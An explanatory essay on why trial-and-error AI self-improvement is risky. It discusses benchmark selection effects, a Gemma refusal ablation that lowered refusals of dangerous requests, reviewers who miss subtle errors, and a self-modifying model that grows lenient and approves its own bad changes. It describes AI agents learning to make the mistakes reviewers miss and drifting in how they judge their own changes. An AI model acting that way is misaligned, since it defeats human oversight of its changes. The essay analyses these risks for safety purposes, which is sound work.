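Testing can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a system solves half of its tasks, and its makers test 100 changes that have no effect, each on a new set of 200 tasks. By chance alone, the best of the 100 will typically look about nine percentage points better than the original. Testing the winner on fresh tasks would expose the false improvement, which is one reason the held-back benchmark in Chen's study matters.

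Testing a change on new tasks of the same kind won't reveal damage that those tasks don't measure. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activity that makes it refuse requests, its detection of injected thoughts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false reports rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Someone who measured only detection would have seen a large improvement, and might not have noticed that the model had also become less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Macar's team knew what they were removing, but a program that tried thousands of changes and kept the highest scorers would not know what its changes had removed.

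Human reviewers may not catch such problems. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody has detected. If agents make 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95 of the obvious ones but only 20 of the subtle ones, then 80 of the 85 remaining mistakes are subtle. Agents that learn from the reviewers' approval will tend to make more of the kinds of mistakes that reviewers miss. Using other AI systems as reviewers may not help much, because systems with the same weights or training data are likely to miss the same mistakes.

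Trial and error can also stall when an improvement requires several changes at once. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku add by carrying, someone would have to change the path that estimates the sum, the path that finds the last digit, and the way the two combine. Changing only one would probably make the model's answers worse, so a search that accepts only improvements would reject every first step. A search can get past this by keeping some worse versions for a while, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, or developers can train a new network from scratch. Both take more computing power than deliberately making the right three changes.

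Engineers and doctors have long accepted the drawbacks of using things they don't fully understand. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency in 1824. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. By then, doctors had learned from experience that aspirin could make the stomach bleed.

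Vane's discovery also helped to explain the bleeding, because prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Chemists later found that two related enzymes make prostaglandins, and designed drugs to block mainly the one more involved in pain. One of these drugs, Vioxx, was easier on the stomach, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Understanding the enzymes had allowed the chemists to plan an improvement that trial and error might never have found, but they still needed a trial to discover this risk.

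Self-improving AI carries a risk that drug research does not, because a change to a model's weights may affect how well the model judges the next change. A model that had become slightly too lenient might approve a series of bad changes, each of which made it more lenient. Its makers could guard against this by having people or an unmodified copy judge the changes, but the copy might eventually be too weak to assess later versions.
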